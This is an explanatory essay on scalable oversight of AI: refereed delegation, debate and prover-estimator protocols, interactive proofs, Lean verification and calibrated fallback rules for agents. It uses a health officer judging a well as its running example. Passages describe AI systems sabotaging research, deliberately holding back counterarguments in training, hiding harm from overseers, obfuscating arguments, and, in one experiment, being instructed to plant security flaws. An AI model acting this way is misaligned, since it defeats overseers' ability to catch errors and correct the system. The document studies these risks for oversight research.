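In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. They had in mind a client who pays other companies to train a model and can't check the work. A lazy company might stop training early, and a malicious one might plant a hidden flaw. The client gives the same job to at least two companies and acts as referee if their results differ.

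Verde first finds the training step where the companies diverged. Each company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training, and sends their fingerprints to the referee. The referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, and the companies rerun the stretch just before it with more closely spaced checkpoints. Because fingerprints are short, sending up to about a hundred at once is quicker than halving the stretch each round. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds narrow a million training steps to one, and each company repeats less than 1.1% of its original work.

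A single training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to recompute, so Verde narrows the dispute to one operation within the step. The step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and the companies send a fingerprint for each. The referee finds the first operation where the fingerprints differ. If one company used the wrong operation, she can tell from the client's specification without calculating anything. If both used the same operation and inputs but got different outputs, she recomputes that operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

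The method works only if honest companies get identical results, down to the last digit. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. A machine that kept three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Different chips add in different orders, so two honest companies could end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, but on one chip it increased the training time of a language model with a billion parameters by 67%, and that of a much smaller one by 312%. The software also worked only for jobs that ran on a single chip, whereas developers train large models on many chips.

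At least one company must also be honest. If all of them are dishonest and give different results, the referee will expose all but one and accept that company's wrong result. If they all give the same wrong result, there is no dispute and she accepts it without checking anything. Arun and colleagues warn that companies might collude, or have the same fault because they rent the same data center.

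The method in Verde checks only whether a company followed its instructions. In the well case, it could show that the system ran its statistical model correctly, but not that the model was suitable for this outbreak.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

Some disputes concern a measurement that is expensive to make. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) give the example of a researcher choosing between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. She can see each model's predictions but not how it works, and checking a prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them. Two better-equipped parties offer to help, and at least one of them is honest.

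She could pick a sample of proteins and ask both parties for the true result and each model's prediction. If their reports differ, she checks one of the differences herself. Since one party is honest, once she finds a false report she can trust all of the other party's figures. One experiment therefore settles the dispute, however large the sample is.

A random sample doesn't help much when the models are almost equally good. If they differ on one protein in a million, she might examine a million before finding one that separates them. Canetti and colleagues devised a way for the parties to help her sample only from cases where the models differ, without letting a dishonest party bias the choice. If she scores predictions as right or wrong and wants a model whose error rate is at most 10% higher than the better model's, she needs a sample on the order of a hundred cases, however rarely the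 models differ. With only one party to help her, she might have to check the truth in nearly every possible case to match this precision.

The two parties do the work instead. Unless they already know a lot about the models, they may have to examine every possible input, over a billion if each consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid such exponential work, assuming certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe.

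### From computations to arguments

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed settling arguments in words by a similar process. One AI system defends an answer by breaking it into simpler claims, and an opponent picks a claim to attack. The defender then breaks that claim down, and the two systems continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the hope that people will fully understand why an answer is correct and won't have to defer much to the model.

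*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a large change to a computer program. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function's steps, and the reviewer attacks the step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The human can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

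Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power could settle very hard problems this way if both debaters had unlimited computing power. With real debaters, an argument differs from a disputed computation in how the error is found. In refereed delegation, the honest party has done the same computation, so comparing the two records reveals the error automatically. In a debate, the system chooses how to break down its argument, and the challenger may have reached the opposite conclusion by a different route. The challenger then has no matching record to compare and must find the false claim itself.

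Making the debaters write out every step in advance would help, and three of the same researchers proposed a protocol of this kind in 2024. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, but a program's author would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument broken into steps a human can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

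### A flaw that nobody can locate

A challenger can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. If it guesses, its opponent divides that range into ten more and makes the same claim about each. Obfuscated arguments also emerged in earlier experiments on debate, without relying on special mathematics.

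The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an analysis of a well rests on 100 claims, all of which must be true. If the analysis is wrong, exactly one claim is false, and neither the system nor the challenger knows which. The officer can judge any claim correctly but has time for only one. The challenger is rewarded for winning, so it objects to every analysis. Of 1,000 analyses, 900 are right.

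| Rule | Wrong analyses that stand | Right analyses set aside |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger must name the false claim | 99 | 0 |
| A general objection is enough | 0 | 900 |

If the challenger has to name the false claim, it can only guess, and 99 of the 100 wrong analyses are accepted. If it only has to say that there is an error somewhere, it can say this about the right analyses too, and they are all rejected. Checking one claim at random hardly helps the officer tell right analyses from wrong ones. She will find a true claim every time in a right analysis and 99% of the time in a wrong one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.01.

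A general objection would be useful evidence only from a challenger that sometimes stayed silent, and this one objects to every analysis.

If the officer had more time, the number of claims she needed to check would depend on how the argument was built. If just one of 100 claims were false, she would have to check 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. But if the analysis could be wrong only when at least 25 of its claims were false, ten random checks would give her about the same chance of finding a false one. A weak overseer can test an argument much more easily when it fails only if many of its claims are false.

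### Dividing the burden between a prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the challenger doesn't have to locate the flaw. The prover, which is the system defending its answer, breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator takes the challenger's place and states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

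The prover gains if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses if it gets the direction wrong. In the last round, the human's ruling shows whether there was an error. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims, so the estimator risks a loss if it contradicts itself. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's opening probability favors the prover's answer.

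In one of the wrong analyses with 100 claims, exactly one claim is false, so the estimator can rate the conclusion false and assign each claim a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and challenges 99% as too low, it gains 0.01 if the claim is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if the claim is false. Its average gain is therefore zero unless it knows which claim is false.

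The estimator must therefore commit to consistent probabilities, and the prover must show that a particular one is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins. The default is now against the output, so a system can't win by making its argument too complicated to check.

This can make a right answer hard to defend. If all 100 claims are true, the estimator can still reject the conclusion while giving each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover can gain only 0.01 by objecting that 99% is too low. To guarantee that honest provers win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the provers' arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. When the conclusion depends on all 100 claims being true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each claim can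 add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

They contrast this with a claim that most published studies support a drug, where 40 of 60 studies do. The majority disappears only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong, so an estimator that denies the conclusion must give each of them an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. If the protocol is set for ρ = 4, the value in this example, and the argument has one layer of subclaims, a right answer earns the prover 1/16, or 0.0625, from an honest estimator. An estimator that lied would lose more than that, at least 0.25 on a single study, so it does better to tell the truth, whereas with the 100 claims it would lose only 0.01 and does better to lie.

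Setting the protocol for a ρ of 100 would protect the longer argument, but it would shrink the reward for a right answer to 1/10,000, leaving very little signal for training. The reward also shrinks with each extra layer of subclaims, so the protocol is most useful for arguments with a low ρ and few layers.

An analysis of the well could be fairly stable if it rested on many household histories, most of which supported the same conclusion. It would be less stable if it had to rule out ten other sources of infection, since overlooking any of them could change the conclusion. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

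### What the proof does and doesn't establish

Under these rules, a prover that has a stable argument and correct answers to all its subclaims can guarantee itself a minimum average reward against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the average reward for wrong answers close to zero, even if the prover's argument is unstable. If developers train both models until neither can do much better, the prover should answer nearly all questions correctly, as long as it can nearly always find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer correctly. Unstable arguments mostly lead the protocol to reject correct answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones.

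The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It requires the estimator to have access to the prover's abilities, as it might if both were copies of one model, plus some extra computing power. In the formal bound, this extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims the prover presents at once. That factor is about a billion when q is 10, so a prover with 100 subclaims would have to present them in small groups.

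The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator using the right answers, which nobody has when the protocol is needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator is always adapted to the prover's latest strategy.

Their July 2026 revision also corrected an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others), while the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. They still treat practical training experiments with language models as an open problem. The gains from critics described in the previous section came from much simpler debates, so they don't show whether this protocol would work in practice.

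### When the human judges the last claim wrongly

A referee can run one step of a computation without error, but a person judging a claim in words may get it wrong. Random mistakes do limited harm. If each officer misjudges 10% of claims, a majority vote of three who err independently is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three learned from the same textbook that an infection always appears within two days, they will all wrongly exclude a patient who fell ill on the fifth day, and adding officers with the same training won't help.

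Narrowing a dispute can make such systematic errors more damaging because the debaters choose which claim reaches the judge. Suppose the officer is consistently wrong about 2% of the questions she normally sees. If a debater learns which questions these are and steers its arguments toward them, she could be wrong in far more than 2% of debates.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest letting debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. In one version from the institute, the challenger can replace the human's rulings on up to, say, 2% of questions, but it must fix in advance how it will choose them. An answer can then survive only if some argument for it holds up whichever 2% of rulings the challenger replaces.

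This protects the officer from a limited number of errors even if nobody knows where they are, but it can also reject correct answers. If only a few kinds of question affect whether a well is judged safe, they may make up less than 2% of all questions, and the challenger could replace every ruling that mattered. Someone also has to decide which questions to count. An officer's 2% error rate on ordinary work is also weak evidence of how often she would err on the strange questions that two trained debaters might put to her.

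Buhl and colleagues propose measuring human error in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers know the right answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. Their plan also uses a model to imitate the human judge during training, so the judge's errors would include any the model added.

### Debate in a safety case

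A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The system would work in a data center with no outside connection and be trained through debate to give correct answers.

The argument depends on four conditions. Training must teach the system to debate about as well as it can, and debating well must lead to correct answers in all but a small share of cases. Continued training must keep wrong answers rare while the company uses the system, and the company must be able to tolerate the errors that remain.

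The assumptions about obfuscation, stability and human error all support the claim that good debating leads to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine a full debate that covers every argument and counterargument, with a human judge ruling on every branch, which would be impractical to run. A real debate follows one branch, so they need a proof that it reaches nearly the same result as the full one. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to that proof. They also need evidence that the full debate would reach the truth, that its human rulings are good enough, and that small changes in probability wouldn't alter its conclusions. They had no evidence yet for this last claim and left its place in the argument blank.

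Prover-estimator debate also lets the prover change the meaning of a word between subclaims. When listing the exposed households, the analysis could count a well as "in use" if anyone drank from it, but when dating the outbreak, only if the pump was running. Each subclaim might be true under its own definition even though the conclusion was false. Some other protocols prevent this by letting a debater question its opponent about what it meant earlier, and Buhl and colleagues hope to combine that feature with prover-estimator debate's protection against obfuscation.

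Another gap is that a model might avoid using its best counterarguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Developers could then mistake the result for the best that debate can achieve. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to detect when a model is holding back, such as training the estimator further against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward falls. They say nobody has a reliable method yet, and that their sketch can't currently support a strong argument that a system is safe.

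Even a complete version would mainly show that answers were correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, object that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the debaters convey to the judge.

For important outputs, such as a finished research paper, Buhl and colleagues would hold several debates and accept the paper only if it passed them all. If each debate independently caught a false paper 60% of the time, five debates would let about 1% of false papers through. If each also rejected a sound paper 5% of the time, about 23% of sound papers would be rejected. The 1% figure assumes that the debates miss errors independently, but an error that the human judge can't see could pass all five.

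The sketch assumes that a few mistakes can't do much harm, because the company can retrain the system before they add up. But in the health officer's case, a single wrong answer about the well could make a whole town ill.

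## Rejecting an output unless the system proves it

The health officer could also keep the well shut until the system proves that the water is safe. The system would have to give her evidence she could check herself. If it gave her none, if a check failed or if she ran out of time, the well would stay shut. By the threshold formula, this is the right default when a false acceptance is harmful enough, given the system's record. The system itself has to supply the evidence, so this default doesn't depend on a rival model.

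A good explanation doesn't meet this burden, because the judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiments found wrong answers about as convincing as right ones. The officer needs a check that a wrong output would probably fail, however well the system argued for it.

### How an interactive proof works

Computer scientists have studied such checks since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions and decides whether to accept it. The procedure is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. It is complete if the verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover. The procedure needs both properties, since a verifier that rejected every claim would make it perfectly sound.

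*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses an example that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a system multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and hands over the product. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of the product and adds the columns that come up heads into a single column. She then adds the same columns of B, multiplies A by that sum, and compares the two answers. If one entry in the product is wrong, she has a 50% chance of including its column, and then the answers will differ. A wrong table fails this check at least half the time, however the errors are arranged.

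After five rounds with fresh coin tosses, a wrong table has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, five rounds take about 30 million additions and multiplications, compared with 2 billion for ordinary multiplication. The system can't prepare for her questions, because it has to hand over its table before she tosses the coins.

### Adding up evidence from checks

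A human verifier makes mistakes that an algorithm wouldn't, and an honest language model may answer a fair question badly. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that allows for both. The overseer keeps an evidence value, which starts at 1 and rises with every check that the claim passes. She accepts the claim when the value reaches a threshold she fixed in advance. She rejects it if it fails a single check or she runs out of rounds. She may ask for explanations, but these add no evidence and use up rounds. If the system revises its claim, she has to start again.

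The threshold is 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/p, where p is the highest chance that a false claim would pass that check. With the coin-toss check and no mistakes, the evidence doubles with each pass, so it reaches 32 on the fifth and she accepts.

Her own mistakes make each pass worth less. If a false claim has at most a chance q of passing when she does the check correctly, and she does it correctly with a probability of at least c, its chance of passing is at most:

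1 − c(1 − q)

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, only the second of which depends on the system being honest. First, the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the system adapts its answers to everything she has asked. Second, if she has enough rounds to reach the threshold, the probability that she accepts a true claim is at least the probability that, in every round, the system answers adequately and she carries out the check correctly.

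Someone still has to supply values for q and c. The structure of the task can determine q, as it does with the coin tosses. It is harder to justify a value for c, because it has to hold even if the system words its answers to make her mistakes more likely. An average success rate from ordinary tests wouldn't show that it does. Zhang and colleagues did not test their procedure with people.

The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how often the system's claims are true, not only on the 5% limit. Suppose the procedure accepts 55% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, it accepts 495 true claims and 5 false ones. If only 100 are true, it accepts 55 true claims and 45 false ones. An overseer needs a much smaller δ when the system is usually wrong.

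### A conference schedule with one conflict

Zhang and colleagues apply the procedure to a conference schedule that a language model presents as free of conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against her own records. In their example, a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer draws the requirement covering that pair, the schedule fails regardless of the model's replies. She has to write the list before the conversation begins, because those replies could otherwise steer her away from the conflict.

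Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing the conflict. It takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%, to 4.8%.

Suppose she carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and any slip makes a requirement that is met look violated. A schedule with no conflicts then passes all 59 checks only about 55% of the time. Her slips could also hide a real conflict, so she needs a 60th check to keep false acceptances below 5%.

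She can do much better by changing the procedure:

| Procedure, with slips in 1% of checks | Schedules with one conflict accepted | Schedules with no conflicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random checks | At most 4.8% | 55% |
| 60 random checks, repeating any that fail | At most 4.9% | 99% |
| Each requirement checked once | At most 1% | 82% |

If she repeats a failed check before rejecting the schedule, she will accept almost all good schedules, as long as her mistakes are independent. With only 20 requirements, checking each one once is also less work than drawing requirements at random. Random checks are more useful when a wrong output would break many requirements, as with the 100 claims in the previous section.

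A long list with a single conflict is much harder to check. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organizer who does each check correctly 90% of the time. If she picked every requirement at random, she would need 332 passing checks to accept the schedule. If she picked at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise followed up whatever looked suspicious, she would need 1,663, because checking suspicious cases has no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. She has time for only 20 checks, so she would reject every schedule, good or bad.

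Dividing a review into small checks helps only if each check is easy enough to offset the added chances of error. Zhang and colleagues compare five coin-toss checks with multiplying the tables directly, using assumed figures for a person's reliability at each. The five checks meet the targets of at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, while direct multiplication has a false acceptance rate of 6.2%. If direct multiplication is assumed to be half as demanding, it meets both targets. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) that give reason for caution. When each judge saw only one step of an argument, judgments of the steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

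### Simulations with a model as verifier

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model, the prover, answered questions and a second, usually weaker, model acted as the verifier. The verifier could challenge, accept or reject the prover's answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from which they used 513 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of initial answers that the verifier accepted unchanged.

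| Prover | Verifier | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 54% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 73% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 25% | 32% |

On GPQA, 94% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with 76% of Sonnet's initial answers. An overseer who used only the accepted answers would have withheld 50 right answers and 40 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

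On the harder test, Haiku accepted a slightly larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model. The difference was not statistically significant. These are only two forms of deception. None of the simulations tests the guarantees, because the verifiers had no prescribed checks and could accept an answer without asking any questions.

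### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics offers the best check of this kind. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. A weaker overseer can therefore rely on the result even if the proof is too long or difficult for her to follow.

OpenAI has published work both with and without such proofs. In August 2026 it announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years, all with complete Lean proofs, as Quartz (2026) reported. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, by a model it had not yet made public. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a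 Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks an argument if someone formalized that argument.

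According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. If OpenAI had released only those, it would have held back more than half of the main results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, most of the work held back for lack of a Lean proof would have been good. But OpenAI is still adding Lean proofs, so many of those results would have been delayed until their proofs were ready.

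### What the formal statement says

Lean checks the theorem someone typed, which may differ from the one they intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a system leaves out one condition and writes that every such number is the sum of a prime and another whole number. That is trivially true, because the prime can always be 2, and Lean would accept the proof. To notice the missing condition, a person has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on.

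Reading a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, but it still takes someone who knows the subject. Infobae reported that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Lean can't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing.

The written paper may also differ from the formal proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two proofs did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) traces such differences line by line. At one point the two proofs split an expression differently,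 and the written proof relies on a published result that the Lean proof doesn't use.

Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem is true even if the paper has a gap. Anyone who wants to learn from the paper still has to check it separately. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can accept it without understanding the proof.

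### Training systems to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a system to make its work easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can verify. Zhang and colleagues report that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found this training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

Later work moved the check from training to use. Amit and colleagues (2025) trained Self-Proving Models, which must prove each answer to a fixed verification program. The program is sound against every prover, so training affects only how often the model proves a right answer, which the researchers measure as an average over many questions. If training goes badly, the system will prove fewer of its right answers, but the overseer won't accept more wrong ones.

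### Holding back actions

AI agents also take actions, such as changing a company's code, and often nobody can prove beforehand that an action is harmless. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the agent a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and as results come in, they adjust how hard it is for another action to replace it.

The agent scores how useful each possible action would be, and several weaker overseers score the same actions. For each action, the method takes the absolute difference between each overseer's score for that action and its score for the fallback, then adds these differences into a penalty. It multiplies the penalty by a number, λ, subtracts the result from the agent's score, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the agent scores a code change at 0.9 and the fallback at 0.3, and the overseers' differences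 add up to 2. The method then picks the fallback if λ is above 0.3.

After each action, λ rises if the action did harm and falls if it didn't. The rule is:

new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target rate)

Harm is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. With a target rate of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful one, which matches the target rate of one in 20.

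Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the number of actions grows. If λ starts at 0 and the fallback always wins once λ reaches 3, the excess with this step size is at most 11 divided by the number of actions, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.4 after 3,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It requires that the fallback never does harm, that the overseers' scores separate every other action from the fallback, and that someone learns whether each action did harm.

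A weaker overseer may not be able to meet the last requirement. If she notices only half of the harmful actions, the method will keep the harm she sees near 5% while the true rate is near 10%. If she notices none of them, λ will keep falling. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates random errors in these reports and limited delays, but a system that hides its harm causes errors in one direction.

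The method was tested on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each fix and four random files from the project. The fallback was Sonnet's lowest-effort fix, which never had a planted flaw.

| Rule | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
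|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% target it recovered little of the work lost to the fallback. The table overstates the loss, because a fix with a planted flaw still counted as solving the problem if it passed the project's tests. The researchers knew where they had planted the flaws, so they could always tell the method whether its last choice had been harmful.

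Overman and Bayati acknowledge that an average rate is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. For example, a health department with a 5% target could open five contaminated wells in every hundred and still meet it.

### Work that has no cheap check

Much valuable work is hard to check, and an overseer who insists on proof will reject it however good it is. Zhang and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't cover creative work, contested judgments, or questions for which the evidence is unavailable. In the well analysis, the system might be right that no other source of infection fits the pattern of cases, yet have no way to prove it. The officer can't write a complete list of other sources to draw from, so she can't say how likely a random check would be to expose a mistake.

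One reply is that a rejection means only that the system hasn't proved its claim. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an overseer's software could report whether a claim failed a check or ran out of time. The officer could then return a failed analysis to the system and send one that ran out of time to a challenger or a specialist. OpenAI is doing something similar with its claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reported that five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. Other mathematicians can't check the claim in the meantime.

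Sometimes the overseer can ask for evidence that she can judge without resolving the hard part. If the officer needs to know whether people can drink the water now, clean samples taken over several weeks would be good evidence, whatever she thought of the statistical model. The samples would not show whether the well caused the outbreak, but she could open the well without settling that question.

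A more capable system may also produce more proofs. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. If formalizing becomes faster, an overseer who insists on proof will reject fewer correct results, even as the capability gap grows. This doesn't apply to advice on where to dig the next well, because a more capable system doesn't make the outcome easier to verify in advance.

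Insisting on proof may also change which claims the system offers. If developers reward only proved claims, training will favor claims that are easy to prove. The system might then prove that Tuesday's sample met the legal limit for bacteria without showing whether the well is safe. The officer should write down the claim she needs before the system begins, and reject a proof of anything weaker.

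## Reviewing the procedure and the reasons instead of the answer

When the health officer can't judge an answer and the system can't prove it, she can still examine how the system did the work. She can check whether it used all the patient records, whether it answered the objections people raised, and whether its reasons support its conclusion. Judges take this approach when they review expert agencies. Most trained only in law, yet they rule on decisions about toxicology, nuclear waste and car safety that they could not have made themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution.

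### The dispute over lead in gasoline

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in steps, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". People also take in lead from food and old paint, so researchers could hardly isolate the effect of exhaust. Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the rules, and in December 1974 two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court in Washington, set them aside. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the majority required the EPA to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population, and held that it had not done so.

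Nine judges then reheard the case, and in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) five of them upheld the rules. They held that the EPA had to show only a significant risk of harm, and they worked through the studies, including one of women who lived near highways. Women living about 4 meters away averaged 23.1 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, while those living 38 and 122 meters away averaged 17.4 and 17.6. In a second neighborhood, women living 34 and 457 meters away had nearly equal levels, and the companies argued that this cast doubt on the first result. But the study had found that lead in the air fell by more than 60% within the first 30 meters. Both groups in the second neighborhood lived farther away than that, so their levels should have differed little. A reader with no training in toxicology can see that this answers the objection.

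Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to uphold the rules but thought judges should not assess science in this way. He called review of such evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable, because judges with opposing views would each produce a plausible but simplistic account of the data. Four of the nine judges read the same record and found the EPA's case too weak, which gives his worry some support. He wanted courts to insist on a procedure that leads to a reasoned decision, which scientists and the public could scrutinize. He also wanted agencies to organize and digest their evidence so judges would not have to search the whole record.

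Judge Harold Leventhal agreed that the first panel had gone too far, but he thought Bazelon was telling judges to give up. Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough background to follow the argument, though not to decide the technical question themselves. If a challenger's objection had some factual support and the agency could not point to evidence that explained its result, he thought the court should send the decision back. He preferred no review to a "charade" in which judges approved decisions they had not understood. Bazelon did accept that a court could sometimes find a scientific decision irrational, so the two mainly disagreed about how readily judges should examine the substance.

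Leventhal is right about the first step for an AI overseer. A capable system will write some reply to every objection, so the officer learns little from getting one. She has to read the reply and check whether it answers the objection, as the distances from the highway did. Bazelon's warning applies when she starts deciding which of two technical arguments is stronger. As the capability gap grows, she will be able to follow fewer replies, so a procedure that depends on her reading them will protect her less.

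The U.S. Supreme Court rejected part of Bazelon's approach in 1978, when it held in *Vermont Yankee* that courts generally can't impose procedures beyond those the statutes require. The D.C. Bar describes the decision as a veto of his approach, which would have let courts order steps such as cross-examination. The decision limits courts, but an AI overseer can set whatever procedure she likes before the work begins. The officer could require the system to list every patient it excluded and why, or to submit its plan before it sees the water samples.

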